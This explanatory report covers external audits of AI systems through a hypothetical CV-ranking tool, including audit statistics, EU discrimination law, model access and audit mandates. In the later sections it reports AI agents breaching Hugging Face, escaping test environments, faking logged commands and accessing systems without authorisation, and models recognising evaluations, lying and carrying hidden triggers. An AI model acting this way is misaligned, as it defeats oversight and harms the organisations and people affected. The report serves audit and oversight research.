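Some requirements concern failures that should almost never happen, such as giving a readable CV a score of zero. If the system's true failure rate is r, the probability of seeing no failures in n independent queries is (1 − r)^n. This probability is 5% when r is about 3/n, so an auditor who sees no failures can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 3/n.

After 300 uploads without a failure, she can rule out only failure rates above 1%. To lower that bound to 1 in 10,000, she needs about 30,000 queries without a failure. If one fails, the bound rises to about 1.6 in 10,000, and she would need about 47,000 queries in total, with no further failure, to bring it back down. Even a rate of 1 in 10,000 means 100 people wrongly rejected a year if the system scores a million CVs in that time.

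The bound applies only to the kind of input she drew. If she sent the same CV 30,000 times, she would learn only about that CV. Cen and Alur make the general point that an auditor can't calculate either error rate without assumptions about where the inputs come from.

### Many tests, and queries chosen along the way

An auditor who tests four traits in five occupations runs 20 tests. If the system is entirely fair and the tests are independent, each test has a 5% chance of a false positive, but the chance of at least one is 64% (1 − 0.95 to the power of 20). The simplest correction divides the tolerated rate by the number of tests, which gives 0.25% for each. The matched-pair result above, at 0.07%, would remain significant after this correction, but a result at 2% would not. With the correction, she needs more data to detect the same gap. Cen and Alur add that regular audits of the same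 system raise the same problem, especially when the number of audits isn't known in advance, and that reusing old data in a new audit also invalidates the usual guarantees.

Looking at the results early also raises the false positive rate. If the auditor checks after every 100 pairs, up to 1,000, and stops as soon as p falls below 5%, her real false positive rate is about 19%. She can avoid this by fixing the number of pairs in advance, or by using a sequential test, which sets a stricter threshold for each look.

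An auditor can reasonably choose queries based on earlier answers. If nurses' CVs show a larger gap than drivers' CVs, it makes sense to send more nurses' CVs, and Cen and Alur note that such adaptive testing can find more violations for the same rate of false positives. But the calculation has to account for how she chose the queries. If she searches through hundreds of CVs for the ones with the largest gaps and then runs an ordinary test on those, she will find a "significant" difference in almost any system. A safe approach is to search with one set of CVs and test the resulting suspicion on a fresh set. A failure she found by searching still proves that the system can fail, but she can't use it to estimate how often it does.

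### Queries, computing power and access

An auditor who can make only a few queries might hope to compensate by looking inside the model. Goyal and colleagues tested this in November 2026. They trained 1,650 small classifiers, each with five inputs and its own artificial dataset, and adjusted the training so that some had large fairness gaps and others small ones. They then trained a separate neural network, the probe, to do the auditor's job, using 1,155 of the classifiers, whose true gaps they had measured. The probe estimated the gaps of classifiers it hadn't been trained on, using between 4 and 100 queries for each estimate.

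| Resource increased | Reduction in average error (gap on a scale from 0 to 1) |
|---|---|
| Queries, with probes of 10,000 parameters or more | 0.04 to 0.10 |
| Computing power, meaning the size of the probe | 0.02 to 0.10 |
| Access, from the bare prediction to the inner layers | 0.01 to 0.03 |

With 100 queries and a large probe, the classifier's predictions alone gave quite accurate estimates of the fairness gap, and further access hardly helped. The researchers explain that this gap is a difference between two averages of the outputs, so the outputs already contain the necessary information, and the main limit is how many outputs the auditor has.

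The exact numbers won't carry over to a commercial product, because the classifiers were tiny and nobody auditing a ranking system has 1,155 similar systems with known gaps to learn from. Without a probe trained on such systems, 100 queries would leave a margin of error of about 18 points either way at selection rates near 30%, so a real auditor depends even more on the number of queries. The explanation should still hold for any system whose outputs the auditor can average, but not for every kind of audit. In the same paper, access mattered more for detecting manipulated answers and lies.

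### From a gap to a legal presumption

EU discrimination law is mostly in directives, which member states must turn into national law. *Council Directive 2000/78/EC* (2000) covers religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation at work, and other directives cover sex and ethnic origin. Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably than others in a comparable situation because of one of these traits. Indirect discrimination means applying an apparently neutral rule that puts a group at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule has a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it.

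Under Article 10 of the directive, a person who feels wronged must first establish facts from which a court may presume discrimination, but she doesn't have to prove her whole case. The burden of proof then shifts to the defendant, who must prove there was none. In Cen and Alur's terms, the court begins by presuming compliance and can switch to presuming a violation partway through. The rule doesn't apply in criminal proceedings. *Proving discrimination* (Mealha, 2026), a seminar presentation by a legal adviser at the EU's General Court, lists matching provisions in the directives on sex and ethnic origin.

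An audit can supply the facts for the first step, and its design affects which kind of discrimination they suggest. If changing only the name lowers the score, that points to direct discrimination, which an employer can justify only in narrow circumstances (more widely for age). A gap in scores between real male and female applicants points to indirect discrimination, which the employer may be able to justify.

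No EU directive or judgment sets the size of gap that triggers the presumption. As a rule of thumb, American agencies treat a selection rate below four fifths of the most successful group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. In the EU, national courts decide case by case. In *Villar Laiz* (2019), the Court of Justice of the European Union said they should compare the proportion of men affected by a rule with the proportion of women affected, and check whether the figures are significant or reflect chance or a short-term phenomenon. That case concerned pensions for part-time workers, who made up 7.37% of male employees and 24.38% of female employees in Spain.

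The Court's best-known case on the size of a gap involved a British rule that protected employees against unfair dismissal only after two years in a job. According to the *Handbook on European non-discrimination law*, in *Role of statistics and other data*, 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met the condition, and the Court indicated that these figures didn't show a considerably smaller percentage of women. A gap that size would be statistically significant even in a sample of 1,000 men and 1,000 women (p ≈ 0.00002), but the Court was asking whether it was large enough to matter legally. It also said a smaller disparity could be enough if it was persistent and relatively constant over a long period. A fixed threshold would make it hard to take duration into account, but without one, providers and auditors have to guess what a court will accept.

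A very large disparity can also fail to establish a disadvantage if it is measured in the wrong group. In the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Alcampo and Others* (2025), a Spanish cashier who had cut her hours to look after a child received a lower pension after an accident at work. She could point out that 90.15% of the workers who had reduced their hours for childcare were women. The Court held that this wasn't enough, because the pension rule hurt only people who had an accident while on reduced hours, and apparently only from the third year on. There were no figures for that smaller group. By contrast, Global Workplace Insider's *Transparency of remuneration* (2025) reports that Germany's Federal Labour Court found indirect discrimination in a collective agreement's rule on overtime bonuses, where over 90% of the employer's own part-time staff covered by the agreement were women.

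A gap in the ranking system's results measured across all the provider's customers may therefore not help an applicant suing one employer. She needs figures for that employer's vacancies, settings and cut-off, which she usually doesn't have. The Court has softened this requirement a little. Mealha cites the 2019 judgment *Schuch-Ghannadan* for the principle that a claimant's difficulty in getting evidence must not defeat the directives' purpose.

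Once the presumption stands, the defendant can still win. An employer might show that the gap among real applicants comes from a requirement for a forklift licence, and that the job involves driving forklifts all day. In the British case, the government argued that the two-year rule encouraged recruitment, but the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Court of Justice clarifies the concept of indirect discrimination* (1999) explains that "mere generalisations" of this kind are no justification. In *Villar Laiz*, Spain had a legitimate aim in linking pensions to contributions, but it reduced part-timers' pensions twice, and the second reduction went further than necessary.

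Outsiders have already used an output test to trigger a presumption of discrimination by an algorithm. The campaign group Global Witness, which had no access to Facebook's algorithm, placed real job advertisements on the site in several countries and recorded who saw them. MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model* reports that men made up 90.9% of the audience for typically male jobs such as mechanic, and women made up 78.6% of the audience for typically female jobs such as preschool teacher. In February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, an equality body that issues opinions rather than court judgments, accepted this as grounds for presuming indirect discrimination and found that Meta, Facebook's owner, had failed to rebut the presumption. The Institute also said that Meta should have monitored and adjusted its algorithm,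 according to Dotto's CNN report, *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules* (2025).

The directives give a rejected applicant no general right to see the employer's information about other candidates. But in *Meister*, a 2012 hiring case, the Court of Justice held that a refusal to disclose any information can help establish the presumption of discrimination. An employer who won't release the ranking system's scores may therefore strengthen a claim that began with an outsider's small sample.

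## What input/output testing misses, and what further access adds

Matched CVs can show that the ranking system gives men's names 1.4 points more than women's, but not whether the difference comes from the training data, the provider's instructions or the software that reads the CVs. If they show no difference, the auditor still doesn't know how the system scores the kinds of CV she didn't send, or whether the provider recognised her account. Casper and colleagues argue from problems like these that black-box access is insufficient for a rigorous audit. Cen and Alur call it the minimum that every auditor should have. The two positions are compatible, so the dispute is over how much to rely on an audit based on outputs alone.

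### The case against relying on outputs

Casper and colleagues first argue that there are too many possible inputs to test them all. Twenty yes-or-no facts about an applicant already allow more than a million different CVs, and real CVs are free text. Auditors have to guess which CVs matter, and no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about the CVs they didn't test without further assumptions. This is a serious problem for a claim such as "the system never gives a qualified nurse a zero", but it matters much less for the fairness gap, because a random sample gives a good estimate of an average however many CVs are possible.

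Failures with an unusual trigger are the hardest to find by sampling. For example, a model might have learned in training to give top marks to any CV that contains a certain odd phrase, and an auditor could send it 30,000 ordinary CVs without including that phrase. If she has the weights, she can calculate gradients, which show how a small change in each part of the input would change the score, and use them to search for inputs that make the system fail. Casper and colleagues report that, for systems that process images, this works much better than unguided search.

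The advantage of white-box access is less clear for text, because words can't change by tiny amounts and some of the best attacks on language models are prompts written by hand. Researchers found several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by running a white-box search on an openly available model and then trying the results on the closed one. An auditor without the weights can do the same, but the attacks may not work on the closed model.

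It is also hard to identify the cause of harmful behaviour from outputs alone. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, imagine a financial firm whose AI assistant starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product and eventually makes an unauthorised transaction. The cause might be poisoned training data, a corrupted entry in the assistant's reference documents, a malicious instruction hidden in its input, an update to the model or a weak check on transactions. The firm can examine the logs, instructions and documents, but not the inside of the model. The model's provider can test whether the behaviour came from poisoned training data. A regulator who sees only the harmful outputs has to infer the cause indirectly, with much less certainty.

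A repair may be superficial if the cause of the problem is unknown. According to Casper and colleagues, the main remedy for problems found by black-box testing is to train the system further on the examples that went wrong, which can leave the underlying fault in place. After such training, the ranking system might treat the names the auditor tested equally but still mark down career breaks.

Explanations are hard to check for a related reason. The usual black-box method is a sensitivity analysis. If deleting a career break raises a CV's score by 4 points, the auditor knows that the break lowered that CV's score, but not how it did so or whether the same holds for other CVs. A language model's stated reasons aren't a reliable substitute, because they tend not to match the process that produced the answer.

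With access to the internals, an auditor can check whether the model has the information it would need to misbehave. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that might flatter users by echoing their politics. If no classifier can predict from the model's internal activity whether a user claimed to be conservative or liberal, that is stronger evidence against flattery than a set of conversations without flattery. But they acknowledged in 2024 that such methods were imperfect and that nobody had thoroughly analyzed a large network, so part of their case depended on tools that auditors did not yet have.

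Permission to retrain a model is already useful to auditors. Developers train models to withhold dangerous knowledge, but further training on a small number of examples can bring it back, and retraining lets an auditor find out how few are needed. Access to documents and data can also reveal problems at their source. Researchers who examined widely used training datasets found child sexual abuse material that others had overlooked. Cen and Alur describe how, around 2017, one objective in Facebook's News Feed counted an emoji reaction five times as much as a "like", which unintentionally spread emotional content. Facebook didn't detect the problem until 2019, and the public learned of it from a whistleblower in 2021. An auditor who had read the objective in 2017 could have asked about it then.

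All these objections apply mainly to audits that find no problem. If matched CVs reveal a gap, the gap exists, regardless of what else the auditor couldn't see. A clean result based on outputs alone is weaker evidence, and Casper and colleagues warn that it can do harm by giving the public and regulators unfounded trust. Hartmann and colleagues agree, and want EU law to give outside auditors access to the models and data of at least high-risk systems.

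### The case for outputs as the minimum

Cen and Alur reach their conclusion by elimination. They consider an auditor who has only one of three things: the training data, a description of the training procedure, or the model's structure without its weights. She can spot warning signs with any of these. But the same data and procedure can produce many different models, which may differ in accuracy and fairness, so she can't determine from any one of the three how this particular model behaves. An assessor who reads the ranking system's files without running it can't determine how it behaves either. Cen and Alur compare black-box access to crash-testing a car, and access to the weights to crash-testing it and also being able to inspect every part.

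Output tests also have practical advantages. If the auditor works through the finished product, she tests the CV reader, the provider's instructions and the cut-off together with the model. She can test before launch, using CVs that no applicant has sent yet. Because the test doesn't depend on how the system works inside, she can run the same CVs through next year's version or through 50 competing products. The provider keeps its code, weights and training data to itself, though some secrets can still leak. Goyal and colleagues point out that people have used ordinary API access to extract training data and to train imitations of a model.

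Google went further than Cen and Alur when it lobbied on the draft AI Act in 2021. It said there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than access to source code, and gave input/output auditing as an example. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. The claim is partly right, because an auditor can learn little about a trained model's behaviour from its source code. But an auditor who has the weights can run every test that a black-box auditor can, as well as others that require the weights.

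Companies resist deeper access chiefly because they fear leaks. Casper and colleagues describe several safeguards:

- The provider can set up an interface through which the auditor runs her analyses on its servers without being able to copy the weights.
- The auditor can develop her tests on a mock model that she sees in full, after which the provider runs them on the real one.
- She can work in a secure room on the provider's premises. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites in person, with more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries.
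- Contracts and professional rules can bind her to secrecy, as they do financial auditors.

The second safeguard requires the auditor to trust the provider to run the right test on the right model. The first is harder to build than it sounds, because some harmless-looking combinations of internal data would let the auditor reconstruct the weights. Someone therefore has to decide which requests the provider may refuse.

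Access to data may not help an auditor if the data are poor. Zaccour and colleagues warn that a company can claim to be cooperative while using low-quality data to hide disparities. Synthetic data, which software generates to resemble real records, are a particular risk because they may omit unusual cases, and members of minorities are more likely to be among those. For measuring a simple fairness gap, a good table of totals may be more useful to an auditor than thousands of degraded individual records.

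### When the auditor gets different answers from the customers

Cen and Alur write that black-box results are "guaranteed to be faithful" to how an AI system would behave in practice, whereas human recruiters can misreport their preferences during an audit. This contrast is too strong, because the company that operates an AI system may also arrange for it to behave differently under test. Cen and Alur later list protection against manipulation as a subject for future work.

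The best-known precedent comes from the car industry. Regulators used to test a diesel car's emissions in a laboratory, with the car on rollers following a fixed driving pattern. This was an input/output test, because they measured the exhaust and didn't examine the engine's software. Volkswagen had installed software that detected the test and only then switched the emission controls fully on. In 2013 researchers at West Virginia University put portable instruments in cars and drove them on ordinary roads, where one Volkswagen emitted up to 35 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The road tests didn't show the cause of the discrepancy, and for more than a year after the results came out in May 2014, the company blamed technical problems. In September 2015 it admitted using the software, which turned out to be in about 11 million cars worldwide.

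An auditor of the ranking system has the same difficulty. Suppose the system returns 71 for a CV when the real product would have returned 64. Because 71 is a plausible score, she could detect the substitution from the score only if she already knew how the real product scores CVs, which is what she is trying to find out.

Goyal and colleagues tested this in the second of their three studies. They trained another 1,500 small classifiers, each giving a yes-or-no verdict. A simulated developer answered each query twice, once honestly and once with the classifier's response to a different input. This second answer reversed the verdict but still looked plausible. As in the fairness study, a probe acted as the auditor. It had to tell honest answers from manipulated ones on classifiers and queries it hadn't seen before.

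They measured success by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which here is the probability that the probe rates a randomly chosen manipulated answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect separation.

| What the probe could see | Effect on AUROC, averaged over different numbers of queries and probe sizes |
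|---|---|
| The verdict only | About 0.50 |
| Also the raw score behind the verdict | + 0.08 |
| Also the layer nearest the output | + 0.06 |
| Also the middle layer | Almost nothing |
| Also the layer nearest the input | + 0.05 |

When the probe had access only to the verdict, neither more queries nor a larger probe made any difference. With further access, more queries helped, up to about 100 per classifier. The ranking system's 0-to-100 score resembles the raw score in this study, and access to the raw score brought the average AUROC to only about 0.58. Access to every layer brought it to only about 0.7, though that average includes settings with a single query per classifier.

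The simulated developer was also easier to catch than a real one might be, because it handed over the true internal activity behind its substitute answer. Goyal and colleagues think faking many layers consistently would be harder for a company than changing one output, but an auditor would need many samples and a capable probe to catch it.

The probe had only one source of outputs, but a real auditor can often get a second. Her simplest precaution is to test unannounced, sending realistic CVs from an ordinary customer's account at ordinary times, so that the provider has no reason to treat her differently. Public authorities in the EU have some powers that help with this. Market surveillance authorities may buy products under a cover identity, and the Commission can have logging switched off while it evaluates a general-purpose model.

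She can also compare her results with what real users received, as the researchers compared the road with the laboratory. If an employer gives her CVs and their scores from live use, she can resubmit the CVs through her test account with the same vacancy, settings and pool of applicants. The scores should agree within the variation she has already measured between identical uploads. If 300 randomly chosen cases all agree, the 3/n rule for rare failures puts the share that would differ below about 1%. A mismatch doesn't prove deception, because the provider may have updated the model in between, but it gives the provider a specific difference to explain.

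The best addition would be proof that the audited version is the deployed one. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. The auditor could compare the hash of the model she tested with the hash of the model that serves customers, but she needs a reason to believe the hash that the provider's servers report. Dehghantanha and Homayoun list proof of the model version among the open problems of their field, since providers can update a model silently and an outsider can't tell which version produced an answer. Secure hardware can sign the server's report of the hash. Cryptographic proofs can also tie an output to particular weights without revealing them, though producing the proof takes far more computing than producing the output. For the ranking system, the proof would have to cover the instructions, the CV reader and the cut-off as well as the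 weights.

### When the model recognises the test

An auditor's anonymity doesn't help if the input looks like a test, because a language model may behave differently on such inputs even when its provider doesn't intend to deceive anyone.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use. Each model was asked up to five either-or questions about where a transcript came from, using 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real conversations and coding sessions. AUROC ranged from 0.76, for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, to 0.89, for Claude Opus 4.6. Within each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families, the newest model tested did best. In 2025, Needham and colleagues had measured up to 0.83 on a different set of 1,000 transcripts, and 0.95 on transcripts of agents at work.

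These figures seem to conflict with Vohra and Ravikiran's finding that models answering in their own words identified only 2% of disguised fairness tests as tests. The difference is partly that Li and colleagues asked directly, and a model that can recognise a test when asked may not do so during a task. Some evidence suggests that models do recognise tests during tasks. Li and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by Apollo Research, a testing organisation, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being evaluated in up to a third of runs in one kind of test. They also cite Anthropic's report on Sonnet 4.5, in which the share of cases where the model wrote that it might be being tested rose from 20% to 80% during training. Counting what a model writes probably underestimates the problem, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports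 that the internal activity of all six models it examined distinguished test prompts from real ones.

A model's recognition that it is being tested matters only if it changes the model's behaviour. Li and colleagues cite several experiments in which researchers strengthened or suppressed the internal signals linked to this recognition, and the models' safety-relevant behaviour changed. A model may behave better because someone is checking, or worse because nothing in a simulation has real consequences, so the bias can run in either direction. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* describes an outside evaluator who declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model voiced suspicion so often that the evaluator considered the tests unreliable.

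No one has shown that a CV-ranking system scores CVs more fairly when they look like tests. But an auditor can reduce this risk with little effort by using real applications and changing only the name, because these lack the tidiness of invented ones. If she has access to the system's internals, she can also check whether her test CVs produce different internal activity from real ones.

### Whether a chatbot's answer is a lie

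If the next version of the ranking system answers recruiters' questions, an auditor may want to know whether its answers about its own rankings are truthful. Goyal and colleagues' third study examined lie detection in four full-size language models of 24 to 72 billion parameters. The models were asked whether simple statements were true, such as that Bishkek is a city, with instructions either to answer truthfully or to deceive. An answer counted as a lie if a model told to deceive gave the wrong answer to a question it otherwise answered correctly. The probe had access to the question and the answer, but not the instructions.

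| What the probe could see | AUROC with 100 transcripts | AUROC with 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| The answer's text | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| Also the probabilities of its words | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| Also the hidden layer nearest the output | 0.92 | 0.98 |

Adding one hidden layer therefore helped slightly more than using 30 times as many transcripts. Each deeper layer added 0.01 or less to the score on average, so an auditor who negotiates for every layer may gain very little over one who gets only the last. How much the internals helped also depended on the model. With 3,000 transcripts and a small probe, the text alone gave a score of 0.91 for Gemma but only 0.78 for Mistral.

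The probes did much worse on kinds of lie that weren't in their training data, such as a model denying knowledge it had or claiming the opposite of its usual description of itself. With full access and all the data, AUROC averaged 0.99 on familiar lies and 0.67 on new ones. On one new kind, where models deliberately gave a wrong answer to a dangerous question, it fell to about chance for two of the three models tested. When probes had access to hidden layers, more training data made results on new lies slightly worse on average. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the probes had partly learned to detect the effect of an instruction to lie, which would be absent when a model lies for another reason.

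An auditor of the chatbot has no dataset of its lies about rankings to train a probe on, so the lower figure is the better estimate of what she could expect. The result also limits Casper and colleagues' argument. A model's internals contain more information than its outputs, but a method that reads them well in one setting can fail in another, and the auditor may not notice.

### Matching access to the question

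These findings favour requesting the access needed to answer each question, rather than the same level of access for every audit. For the ranking system and its chatbot, the minimum access that could give a useful answer is roughly as follows.

| Audit question | Least access needed | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Does a woman's name lower the score? | Scores for CVs that the auditor chooses | Covers only the vacancies and names she tried |
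| Do real male and female applicants score differently? | Scores and sex of real applicants | Doesn't show why |
| Does the system miss suitable women more often? | The same, plus a record of who was suitable | Employers rarely have one for rejected applicants |
| How often does a readable CV get a zero? | Scores for a large random sample | Very low rates need tens of thousands of CVs |
| Is there a hidden trigger that breaks the system? | Weights, for a serious search | Failing to find one doesn't prove there is none |
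| Which component causes the gap? | Logs, and permission to test components separately | Can't explain a fault inside the model |
| Did past hiring decisions teach the model its bias? | Training data, and permission to retrain | Expensive for large models |
| Do customers get the same answers as the auditor? | Outputs from real customers | Without these, even full internals give only partial evidence |
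| Is the chatbot lying about a ranking? | One hidden layer, plus known lies of the same kind | Unreliable on new kinds of lie |
| Did the provider know about the gap, and what did it do? | Internal test results and documents | Depends on complete records |

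## The legal powers needed to make external audits compulsory

An auditor who knows what access she needs may still not get it. The provider of the ranking system can refuse her a licence, close her account, or hand over 50 scores when she asked for 24,000. Without a legal power, she has to accept the provider's decision.

### The argument for compulsion

The case for forcing companies to undergo audits has four premises:

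1. Companies' own assessments miss faults, or companies hide the faults they find.
2. Outsiders can find faults that companies miss or hide.
3. Companies withhold the access that outsiders need when they are free to do so.
4. The benefits of compulsory audits exceed the costs.

Events in 2026 gave strong evidence that self-assessment misses faults, even at the richest AI companies. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not learn its agents had breached Hugging Face until a week later, because its monitoring failed to alert the staff running the test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company had also missed or failed to act on earlier signs that its models were breaking out of test environments.

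Anthropic, another leading AI developer, searched about 141,000 transcripts of its models' security tests and found three cases of unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. It had missed some transcripts, which staff came across in August while assembling material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI. Staff then found a fourth case, which Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes. Preparing for outside scrutiny was therefore enough to expose a fault. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further case as serious.

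Both companies published these failures themselves, which is evidence that they overlooked the faults rather than hid them. Volkswagen's emissions software is a much clearer case of concealment. A company may welcome an outside auditor who could find faults it has missed, but it won't let one in to find faults it is hiding unless it has to.

There is also good evidence that outsiders find weaknesses. METR (2026) reviewed the section of Anthropic's February risk report on AI systems automating AI research, and found that it didn't adequately support its conclusion. METR's reviewers saw extensive non-public data for *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covered the August report. They agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

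Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of "auditing" is premature, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and companies don't make standardised claims about this risk that an auditor could confirm or refute. This is a good reason not to write a detailed audit standard for loss of control yet. It is a weak objection to auditing the ranking system, because an auditor can already test a claim about score gaps.

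The premise that companies withhold access has become harder to defend without qualification. Zaccour and colleagues wrote in 2025 that companies and public bodies grant data access mainly on their own terms, and cited the case of AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group that abandoned an investigation of Instagram under corporate pressure. But Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot assessment in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team was getting "employee-like access". Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that six American companies have agreed under a White House accord to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026.

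So some companies do let outsiders in voluntarily. The better question is how much control they keep when they do.

### Two voluntary reviews

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the investigators' own account of the Hugging Face case, is unusually open about its terms. Two of the three investigators came from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They asked seven questions about what the agents did and why, including one they added at OpenAI's request. The agreement excluded three subjects that a regulator would probably have asked about first: the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the quality of the company's own investigation and planned repairs.

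OpenAI also set the period under investigation, from 26 June to 13 July. That period excluded its agents' earlier use of unauthorised message boards during training, which had begun in May, and the continued compromise of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July.

Within those limits, OpenAI was generous. The investigators had planned to spend two days at its offices, and the company invited them back twice after they pointed out gaps in the data. They concluded that the exercise set an excellent precedent. OpenAI also brought in the security firm CrowdStrike to validate key findings, according to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

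The METR review of October 2026 was much smaller. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed Anthropic's argument that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims their developers never intended. They worked only from the internal version of the company's report. Anthropic could veto or redact their review, which was critical, but did neither. They tentatively agreed that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and they weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring looked weaker than the public evidence suggested.

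The reviewers checked a written argument and did not test any system. Anthropic gave METR far more to examine for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but then redacted most of the evidence that the assessors found most informative.

These cases support a narrower version of the premise. Companies that volunteer for scrutiny decide which questions outsiders may ask, which data they may see and what they may publish. The companies can also stop at any time. Those in these cases were under intense public attention, which a firm selling CV-ranking software rarely gets.

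### Whether the benefit exceeds the cost

The cost of an audit hardly depends on the size of the provider. If auditing the ranking system costs €30,000, a provider with 500 customers can recover this by charging each of them €60, but a start-up with three customers would have to charge each of them €10,000. Exempting small firms altogether would be a mistake, because a company with five employees can score a million CVs a year. A law could instead require less frequent audits of products that score few applicants, and have one auditor test each shared product so that employers don't need separate audits. Audits of more complicated systems can cost far more. The Hugging Face investigators used about $400,000 worth of free computing credits in six days.

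Companies have good reason to fear leaks when auditors want weights or training data, but much less reason when auditors want scores. OpenAI's restrictions show how a company may limit disclosure in practice. The investigators' private report contained more than 100 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed them to publish 30.

The shortage of auditors is a more serious problem. METR carried out or helped with every frontier-AI review described above. Zaccour and colleagues note that data protection authorities may have the legal power to audit algorithms but lack the resources, and usually choose other kinds of investigation. Software can only partly make up for the shortage. The Hugging Face investigators delegated most of the reading of about 1,300 very long transcripts to AI agents, which made errors that the humans sometimes didn't notice for a while. If the EU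 required audits of every hiring product in the same year, unqualified firms would take much of the work. Starting with the most widely used products would give the profession time to grow.

A bad audit can do more harm than no audit. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability*, a paper from an American think tank, warns that a company can use a weak audit to excuse the harm it should have exposed. It cites the US Federal Trade Commission, which often requires companies to obtain an outside assessment when it settles privacy cases. Google submitted one that suggested perfect compliance, although courts had ruled against the company several times in the same period. The assessors had measured Google against its own goals rather than an external standard.

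Making an audit compulsory therefore doesn't by itself make it worth its cost. The fourth premise is plausible for the ranking system if the law sets a criterion that the system's outputs can fail to meet, keeps the cost in proportion to the number of applicants, and prevents the provider from controlling the auditor. The premise is much weaker for risks that nobody yet knows how to measure.

### What a test needs from the law

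The providers most likely to fail an audit will decline one unless the law requires it or gives an authority the power to order it. The law also has to specify what triggers that duty or power. California's SB 53, a law on advanced AI, requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", but Goyal and colleagues point out that the Hugging Face breach didn't count as one. The definition centres on death, injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation, and OpenAI's agents were being evaluated at the time. For the ranking system, requiring proof of discrimination before an audit would be useless, because the audit is how someone would get that proof. A fixed date, a change of model or a reasonable suspicion would be a better trigger.

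The law needs to specify the auditor's level of access, because a right to "relevant information" lets the company decide what is relevant. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts that its staff had found by searching for signs of intrusion. On the third visit it shared 1,196, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the main message board, and the investigators substantially revised their report. An auditor of the ranking system would face the same problem if the provider chose which vacancies she could see. She needs the complete list so that she can draw her own sample.

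She also needs a right to test without notice and at a reasonable speed. If the provider capped her account at ten uploads a day, the 80 uploads in her protocol would take eight days, and the model might change before she finished. OpenAI raised the Hugging Face investigators' limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens (fragments of words) a minute. The investigators found this very helpful, but they had no right to the increase.

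Companies may destroy evidence for good reasons. On 6 July OpenAI replaced a software store that its agents had compromised, which erased the messages that agents had left there. After the breach it deactivated and encrypted the main model, so the investigators couldn't query it. A preservation duty would require a company to keep a sealed copy that an auditor could still run. The logs also need protection from the system under audit. Agents had faked some of the recorded commands in about 7% of the transcripts, though only in small experiments that were easy to spot.

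The powers to enter premises and question staff matter most when the data are hard to interpret. The investigators spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers, partly to learn how the company had assembled the datasets. Without a right to question staff, an auditor of the ranking system might spend weeks on an odd pattern that an engineer could quickly explain, for example as the result of a CV reader dropping the right-hand column.

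### Who chooses and pays the auditor

If the provider chooses the auditor, it can replace a strict one with a lenient one. An auditor who wants next year's contract may therefore give the provider the benefit of the doubt, even without a bribe or an instruction.

In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a way to reduce false reporting by pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. Under the usual system, each industrial plant hired and paid its own auditor, and auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors were much less likely to report falsely that a plant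 met the limit, and the plants then cut their pollution. Because the researchers changed several things at once, the experiment doesn't show how much payment alone contributed, but it suggests that a mandate should cover how auditors are chosen, paid and checked together.

An auditor that takes no fee can still depend on the company it audits. METR takes no payment from companies for such assessments, but it needs them to invite it back. The Hugging Face investigators stand by their conclusions, but write that they were aware their work might discourage companies from calling in outsiders, and that this affected judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction. This pressure would ease if companies had no choice about the next audit. Anthropic's own criteria for an independent evaluator rule out holding shares in the company or depending on it financially or operationally. An evaluator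 that needs a company's permission to work arguably fails the operational test.

### What happens to the findings

A duty of confidentiality protects the provider's secrets and the applicants' data, and without one a court might well refuse to enforce the auditor's access. But if the duty covers everything, the public learns nothing from the audit. METR's terms with Anthropic suggest a compromise: Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether the findings depended significantly on the redacted material. Readers of the November assessment therefore know that they can't check most of the evidence.

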